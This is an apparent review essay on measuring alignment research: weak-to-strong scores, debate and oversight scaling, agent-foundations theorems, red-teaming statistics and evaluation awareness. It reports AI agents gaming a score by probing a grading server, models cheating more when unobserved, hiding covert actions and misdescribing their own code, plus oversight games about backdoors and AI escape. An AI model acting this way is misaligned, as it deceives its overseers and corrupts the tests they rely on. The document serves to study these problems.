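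Even with carefully measured ceilings, the score varies a lot between tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the answers of a roughly GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Changing the training to reinforce GPT-4's own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But when predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment training needs, ordinary training on the weak model's answers usually recovered only about 10%. Describing the method by any one of these numbers would be misleading.

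PGR has the same form as the faithfulness score in interpretability, but the two scales have different things at each end.

### Agent score difference and Elo ratings

Some researchers think judges' accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the example of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on simple maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

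They propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth. The researchers tell the AI to argue for the true answer and record how strongly the judge believes it, then do the same with the false answer. The agent score difference is

ASD = log(belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the AI argues for that)

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores 0, because lying works as well as telling the truth.

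Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithmic score with a version that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, the judge without help 1.24, and consultancy about 0.3.

So consultancy was much worse than no help, whereas in the experiment by Khan and colleagues it was better than no help. This is partly because a judge of school maths can work out the answer alone, unlike a judge who hasn't read the story. The scores also differ, since accuracy includes the cases where the consultant argued for the right answer, while the agent score difference measures how often the consultant could have lied successfully. Two oversight researchers could therefore disagree about whether consultancy helps.

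*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and an AI trying to evade it, and gave each model a separate Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a number, so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. By plotting these ratings against a rating of general ability, the researchers could estimate how oversight would fare as the gap between overseer and AI grew, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

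"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the chance that oversight succeeds when the AI is 400 Elo points ahead of the initial overseer in general ability. The estimate allows for oversight in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
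| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues point out that a judge in a debate has two options and will be right half the time by guessing, while random players almost never win the other games. This difference makes debate seem far ahead. If the scores measured improvement over chance, debate would have covered about 3% of the distance from chance to perfect oversight and come last.

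The trend in debate accuracy was more encouraging than its level. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, by contrast, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

### AI agents that optimised the score

A computer can calculate PGR without human judgment, which is a practical advantage over most measures in alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu, et al.) used this to test whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves.

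Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, had a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents had to train the strong model on the weak one's labels, without the correct answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server, which returned a PGR score. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared their findings on a forum.

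Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, who were adjusting earlier methods rather than inventing new ones. Still, several of the agents' ideas worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail.

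The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model.
- On coding questions, where the task was to say whether a program was correct, agents ran the program and looked.
- Some tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever scored best.
- Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up.

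According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected these entries and disqualified them. But Wen and colleagues say none of them had predicted the tricks, and that when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. A harder set of test questions didn't expose the tricks, because it contained some of the same patterns the agents were exploiting.

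Testing the legitimate methods on other tasks is a better check. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding, because it relied on that model's own first guesses, which were poor there.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, then trains on corrected labels. In the larger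 model, those preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that eliciting them better would help, and one failed attempt with one method is inconclusive.

The transfer results deserve more weight than the 0.97, because unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test set. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a later stage, when agents design the measures as well as optimise for them. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

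The follow-up study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) went beyond PGR. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Their best methods greatly reduced the faults, carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the Sonnet 4 trial provided.

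The study also used a new score, "safety headroom closed", which Anthropic defines as the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect performance that is closed. A rise from 60% to 75% scores 0.375 on this measure, whereas PGR would give 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the ceiling.

### Questions that nobody can grade

All these experiments rely on someone knowing the right answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that humans, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight. A method can do well on every question with an answer key and still fail on the questions it is meant for, and researchers could not detect this from sandwiching scores.

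There are two reasons to expect the tests to be too easy. Burns and colleagues note that their large models had learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, so their knowledge of the tasks may have been easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. A future model will also have learned a great deal about how humans think, and could come to predict what its supervisor would say, including mistakes, instead of what is true. Today's large models seem less able to copy a small model's mistakes.

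The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally in its research agenda that tasks people can easily oversee may be "unusually amenable to alignment methods", and may therefore hide how those methods fail. Harder sandwiching tasks would help only up to a point. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. These would at least test the kind of judgement that alignment research needs, but they are still limited to problems that people managed to solve.

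The institute replies that theory can support the step from gradable tasks to ungradable ones. Researchers would argue mathematically that a method keeps working as tasks get harder, state what the argument assumes, and test those assumptions on current models, so no one would have to grade a superhuman answer. The team has begun to do this for debate in a sketch of a safety case.

Theoretical work has so far found problems with debate as well as support for it. In some debates, a dishonest AI can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. UK AISI calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and is working on a form of debate that avoids it. Even if that succeeds, the proof would usually allow a small share of wrong answers. The standard theory treats those errors as randomly scattered, but a capable and deceptive AI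 might choose where to make them.

Accuracy, PGR and the agent score difference are all averages, so they can hide a rare but serious failure. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst case instead, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough for an AI to escape.

Some of the theory's assumptions can be tested now. For example, nobody yet knows whether obfuscated arguments arise when AIs debate, and researchers could look for them on questions with known answers. If such arguments turn out to be rare, that would support using debate on harder questions too, provided that more capable debaters don't learn to produce them.

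## Theorems in agent foundations

The theorist in the invented example proved that an idealised agent will never resist an operator who switches it off. A result like this has no score. In agent foundations, success means giving a precise definition to a confused notion, such as good reasoning with limited time. The definition should meet requirements that people had already agreed were sensible, and someone should then prove a theorem about everything that fits it.

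### Celestial mechanics before the Moon

The best-known defence of this work is Nate Soares's comparison with spaceflight in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines people who learned to fly before they had calculus or a theory of how moons and planets move. With enough trial and error they might build a rocket that reaches space, but they couldn't aim it at the Moon, because their best tools are based on the assumption that rockets travel in straight lines.

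A theorist in that world might begin by asking how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. A rocket engineer would find this out of touch, since nobody plans to fire rockets from cannons. But people who can't answer the simple question aren't ready to attempt a Moon landing. Soares thought AI alignment was at about this stage. The standard theories of rational agency described agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. No real machine does, so the theories were "incommensurate with our best practical AI designs".

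The comparison has the benefit of hindsight. We know that calculus was the right thing to invent, but Soares admits that early researchers would have struggled to tell fruitful topics from fruitless ones. A Moon landing also needs Newton's account of gravity but not Einstein's, and nobody knows how much theory is enough for AI.

Soares does offer one benchmark, which involves an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money. If researchers could program it to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, he thinks they would have completed a large share of the work. This is a clear target, but it doesn't measure how close anyone is to reaching it.

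### Logical induction

The topics Soares recommended included uncertainty about mathematics. Later that year he and four colleagues published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the agenda's most developed result on the topic.

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone following the rule would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, so the rule works only for someone who has already done all the mathematics.

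Nobody had agreed on what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements, most of them from earlier writers. For example, a good reasoner's 30% predictions should come true about 30% of the time, and it shouldn't be certain of anything without proof. The researchers then proposed a single criterion, which they described as a stock market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price, and the reasoner must buy and sell at that price.
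2. Each day, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements.
3. Traders look at the prices and place orders. Each trader is an efficient computer program, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. To work these out, the researchers value the trader's shares in every way that is consistent with the statements proved so far.

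A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover proves the statement on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before then and makes 50 cents a day forever afterwards, so these prices are not a logical inductor.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce prices that pass the test. The program lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

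Such prices are hard to find because some statements are about the prices themselves. One example is "This statement's price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit. Otherwise, it is false and sellers profit. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

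"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor's prices converge, and that the final probabilities are consistent with one another. A logical inductor also learns patterns faster than the prover can confirm them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. A logical inductor will eventually learn to be almost certain, by day n, that the nth output is one of those three numbers, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program to see which. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it also learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

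The researchers designed their program to meet just two of the 17 requirements: that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it. Ten others followed from these, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. Of the remaining five, one can't be combined with two that the program already meets. The program fails two more because it isn't efficient and can't concentrate on a question that someone wants answered. It is unclear whether it meets the last two.

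Meeting 12 of the 17 requirements doesn't mean that 71% of the problem is solved, because some requirements matter more than others. Garrabrant and colleagues also doubt whether it is desirable to meet one of the 12, the requirement that anyone who knows something should know that they know it.

"Logical Induction" describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use". Their guarantees concern what happens eventually, and for any logical inductor, no program can calculate how long that takes. If one could, you could wait that long and check the probability assigned to a statement. A low probability would mean the statement had no proof, so you could find out whether any statement was provable, which is known to be impossible. The researchers hope the ideas will be useful indirectly, as Ray Solomonoff's earlier, uncomputable theory of prediction was.

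### A theorem about general agents

More recent theorems concern agents that learn. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an AI that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. A general agent is one that can pursue any goal with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can recover a world model. If the true probability of some outcome is p, the error is at most

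√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and within about 0.03 if it can handle 501.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. One requires an action to produce a certain outcome at most k times in a given number of tries, and the other requires it to do so more than k times. A competent agent will usually aim for whichever is more likely. Varying k shows where the agent switches goals, which reveals the probability that the action produces the outcome.

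The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that act at random. Richens and colleagues also ran a small test in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the definition of a general agent. The recovered world models still became more accurate at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents use these models to plan, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

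### Impossibility theorems

Other theorists prove that some combinations of desirable properties are impossible. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, begin with someone who asks a chatbot how a coworker might try to upset them, so they can prepare. The same answer would help someone who wants to upset a coworker. Could a clever enough AI find advice that helps only the first person?

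In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. For a class that includes almost all such games, they proved that three things can't all be true:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The AI can't tell the two apart, so both get the same advice.

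The proof is short. The attacker is at least as good at calculating as the defender, so he can use the advice to find her best strategy. He can then find his own by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that solving the game from scratch is harder than solving it with the advice. If they are wrong, the theorem is still true, but the attacker could solve the game without the advice.

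A result like this can be useful because it shows developers what they would have to give up. They could drop the third condition by vetting users, which some already do for their newest models, or by asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily. But the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that nearly always helps defenders and rarely helps attackers, because the first condition demands perfect help in every game. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure the trade-off in this model. They also say they chose games with directly opposed interests because "helpful" and "harmful" are easier to define there, not because most real situations are like that.

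There is more room for compromise in a second model, where the AI knows facts that the players don't. In one game, publishing some of the facts raises the defender's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, while publishing all of them leaves it at 0.5.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from other impossibility results. One of these is that, for some types of AI system, no procedure can always decide whether a system has a given alignment property. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results, which leave open whether people can verify particular systems. This is a big concession, because programmers regularly prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

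### Proof, definition and assumptions

Any of these theorems can be judged on whether the proof is correct, whether the definitions capture the intended idea, and whether real systems meet the assumptions. Only the first question has a clear-cut answer, which is why Carlsmith treats mathematics as an easier kind of research to evaluate. Software can now check a proof step by step if someone writes it in a formal language.

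A correct proof can still rest on a poor definition. The good regulator theorem, a well-known result from 1970, supposedly established that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it proves only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must act without randomness. The theorem counts any such controller as a model, even one that does the same thing in every situation and contains no information about its surroundings.

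The third question is usually a matter of degree. No real system has the unlimited computing power of the agent in the invented example, but a theorem might still hold approximately for systems that nearly meet its assumptions. To find out, someone has to prove a more general version, as Cifuentes did, or run tests.

AI systems can now write difficult proofs, and software can check them without a person reading every line. This makes the first question much easier to answer, so most of the difficulty is now in the other two. Proof-checking software can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal definition of helpfulness, but not that the definition matches what people mean by the word. Researchers can also more easily keep adjusting a definition until something is provable, which makes a theorem weaker evidence that anyone has understood the problem.

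Making proofs easier to produce should help somewhat with definitions, because researchers can test a definition by deriving its consequences. Logical induction gained much of its credibility this way, and a similar test shows the weakness of the good regulator theorem. But researchers can't learn from more proofs whether a real AI system meets a theorem's assumptions.

### Missing feedback from real systems

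The obvious objection to agent foundations is that empirical evidence rarely reveals its mistakes. An interpretability researcher may discover that an explanation is wrong when a prediction fails, but a theorist who has chosen the wrong idealisation can go on proving correct theorems about it for years. Today's language models weren't built as logical inductors, and it's hard to name a safety decision about them that depended on the theory of logical induction.

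Soares answers that this misunderstands what the theory is for. He never expected an AI to cause a disaster because it mishandled uncertainty about mathematics. He compares the theory to calculus, which people need to avoid unknowingly planning the wrong course, not to help the pilot add up course corrections faster.

In a 2022 post, "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", Soares went further and argued that most alignment research avoids the central difficulty. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. If he's right, researchers could make steady progress on problems they can measure today and still be unprepared for this one.

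This is a reasonable warning about the other agendas, since a problem isn't important just because progress on it can be scored. But it does little to show that agent foundations is working on the right problem. A theorem can also miss the central difficulty, and because theory gets less feedback, the mistake may take longer to notice. The argument supports funding some theory more than it supports preferring theory to the other agendas.

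### Comparing theory with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, has tried to get some of this feedback by measuring its theoretical work numerically. It studies neural networks rather than idealised agents. It aims to estimate a network's average behaviour from the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training, without relying on test runs. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

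Sampling works badly for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

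ARC's standard is that its method should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC acknowledges in the post that it had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress" before adopting this standard. In an early version, the method received an explanation of the network's structure, which could have contained the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure, but has no formal definition of the word.

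The first major result came in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studied a simple kind of network with random weights. The method, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts with statistics about the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because the team hadn't optimised the code for its hardware. The team says it found the details that made the method work only because it was trying to beat sampling, which suggests that a numerical target can help theorists as well as experimenters.

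A clear score also lets outsiders take part. In *predicting a network without running*, the blogger jamesrahenry describes a public contest with more than $150,000 in prizes for estimating a network's average outputs within a fixed limit on computation.

ARC's number can't be compared with a faithfulness score, even though both are supposed to reflect how well someone understands a network. ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm and may be as large and unreadable as the network, so a human might learn nothing from an explanation that is excellent by ARC's standard.

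The networks in the 2026 result were also untrained. Training can create patterns that the current method ignores, and ARC regards trained networks as a much harder problem. Checking the estimates will be difficult too. Researchers can compare an estimate for a moderately rare event with a much longer sampling run, but they couldn't do that for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Confidence in the estimate there would have to come from the theory behind it.

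## Pass rates in red-teaming

The red team in the invented example attacked a model 1,000 times and never succeeded, so the attack success rate was 0% and the pass rate was 100%. But a red team tries only a sample of a huge number of possible attacks, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure, which is the same difficulty ARC wants to overcome.

### What the rate counts

To calculate an attack success rate, a red team has to settle:

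- which behaviours are forbidden, such as helping someone build a phishing website
- where the attacks come from, which might be human testers, another AI model or a fixed list
- how many times to try for each behaviour
- who or what judges whether a response counts as a failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the procedure or the scoring rule can change a red-teaming pass rate even when the model stays the same.

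The name "attack success rate" is also slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate usually counts the goals a red team achieved rather than the individual attacks that worked. Suppose a team tries 50 attacks for each of 100 forbidden behaviours, and 30 of the 5,000 attacks work, spread over 20 behaviours. The team would probably report a success rate of 20%, although only 0.6% of its attacks succeeded.

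### One try and many tries

A model that fails on 1% of tries sounds fairly safe. But an attacker who can make 100 independent tries will succeed at least once about 63% of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The calculation assumes the tries are independent. Suppose models A and B both fail on 1% of single tries. Model A has a 1% chance of failing each time, whatever the request, while model B always fails on one particular request in 100 and never on the others. Their single-try rates are the same, but after 100 tries at every request, the red team will have broken model A on about 63% of the requests and model B on only 1%.

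Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they gave 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 models. Under most settings, the models failed on about 20% of single tries. The share of requests on which they failed at least once in 49 tries varied much more between settings, because some settings spread the failures over more requests.

### No successes in 1,000 tries

A model with a perfect red-teaming record may still have a nonzero failure rate. If a model failed on 0.3% of attacks, a red team would still see no failures in 1,000 independent attacks about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Seeing no failures in 1,000 such attacks therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For any test with no failures, three divided by the number of attacks closely approximates this limit.

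Fairly small tests are enough to rule out common failures. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same level of confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million prompts, which matters if a single failure could be catastrophic. Kaur compared eight existing sets of safety tests with this kind of requirement and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

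The limit of 0.3% also applies only to attacks like those the red team tried. If the 1,000 attacks were small variations on 20 ideas, the team had run closer to 20 tests, and the limit would be about 14%. Real attackers also look for attacks that work instead of picking them at random, so a rate averaged over a sample of attacks is weak evidence about the worst one outside it.

### When two rates can be compared

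Researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are sound if they meet two conditions.

One condition for comparing two rates, called conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind them are themselves comparable. For example, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one. The other condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

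Published comparisons sometimes fail the first condition. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. It counted its own method as successful if the most promising of 392 responses to a request was harmful, but checked only one response per request for the established method. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

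Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeated tries without any attack method. They gave a Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, and it failed at least once on 83% of them. In an earlier study that allowed about the same number of tries, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% against that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of some attacks comes from repetition.

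Problems with validity can begin with the list of forbidden requests. That earlier study included ten requests meant to break AI companies' rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Another supposedly harmful request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that gives harmless help with such a request gets a worse safety score.

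The judge can distort the rate too. On average, the reported rate will be

reported rate = (c × t) + (w × (1 − t))

where t is the true failure rate, c is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and w is the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags. In an example from the paper, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. With one model, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses, so the reported rate is 60%. With the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the reported rate is 46%. The models are equally safe, but one looks considerably worse.

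Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. When a judge records no failures, missed failures matter more than false alarms like these. If the judge in the invented example overlooked half of all real failures, the 1,000 attacks would rule out only true failure rates above about 0.6%.

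### What safety benchmarks leave out

A benchmark removes some of these differences by giving every model the same prompts and scoring rule, but this doesn't ensure that the score measures safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, covering bias and other harms as well as resistance to attack.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
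|---|---|
| Test only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 (79%) |
| State explicitly which risks they cover | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguish between levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity and justify the scale | 14 (7%) |

Only two of the benchmarks were designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. The heavy use of pass-or-fail rates is a problem because these rates count writing an insult and helping to design a weapon as one failure each. Even when benchmarks grade severity, it is often unclear whether going from level 1 to level 2 adds as much harm as going from level 4 to level 5.

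Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by the share of real requests that fall into it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which look similar. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these categories made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Across requests of all kinds, that gives roughly one self-harm failure in 90,000 and one hate or toxicity failure in 15,000, a sixfold difference. This is a better guide to how often failures will happen, but it assumes that real requests resemble the test ones and doesn't measure how bad each failure would be.

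### Safetywashing

Safety scores can also improve just because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with general capability and with the amount of computing used to train the models. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety, which is what the title refers to.

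The scores can be accurate despite the correlation. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer dangerously wrong answers, its users are safer. But the improvement would probably have come with the next model anyway, so it isn't good evidence that a particular piece of safety research worked. The study proposes defining AI safety research as work on goals that can be separated experimentally from general capability. This definition would help funders compare agendas, because they want to know what each one adds to the progress that would have happened without it.

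More capable models don't always do better on safety tests, because a weak model can pass some of them simply by being unable to produce the harmful output. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is far more capable than GPT-2 but might count as less safe because it could produce dangerous material, such as a weapon design, that GPT-2 couldn't.

Since 2024, researchers have become more concerned that a capable model may realise it is being tested, which is another way capability can affect safety scores.

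### Evaluation awareness

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines three kinds of measurement: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for bad behaviour. Fixed tests are the easiest to repeat, so they are useful for comparing successive models. OpenAI discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, alongside the question of whether results from these tests apply in other settings.

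In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recalled that his team first saw spontaneous evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test. The signs were much stronger in OpenAI's o3.

More recent models appear to be even more aware of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for awareness that the model may not express. In 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These figures can't be compared with Hobbhahn's 1% or 2%, which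 counted only what the model wrote. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes the results. cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

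Models may behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to avoid covert actions, which are actions a model conceals from the people it is working for. The training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But the models also mentioned being tested more often, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. According to the paper, this awareness probably explains part of the improvement. The increase in stated awareness is too small to account for the whole improvement in o3, though a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

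A small experiment in November found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated only 7% of the time. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

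The experiment also shows how hard judging can be. In other tests, an automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

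The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which comes close to giving away the purpose. If that is the explanation, a model that guesses the purpose correctly will look safer than it is, and one that guesses wrongly may look less safe, so testers can't correct for this by assuming every score is a bit too good. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap itself, which seems better, although it is only possible for situations that also come up in real use.

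### Monitoring and adversarial auditing

Monitoring avoids some of the problems with fixed tests because it covers what a model does during real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

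Monitoring finds a failure only once the model has started to misbehave, which may be too late if the failure is catastrophic. It also can't show how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't come up, and it depends on the monitor recognising failures when they occur.

Adversarial auditors can create unusual situations on purpose and follow up anything suspicious, so they may find failures that fixed tests and ordinary use would both miss. But their results depend on their skill, time and access, and two teams may search in quite different places. Auditing also doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness, since Anthropic's 43% figure came from audits.

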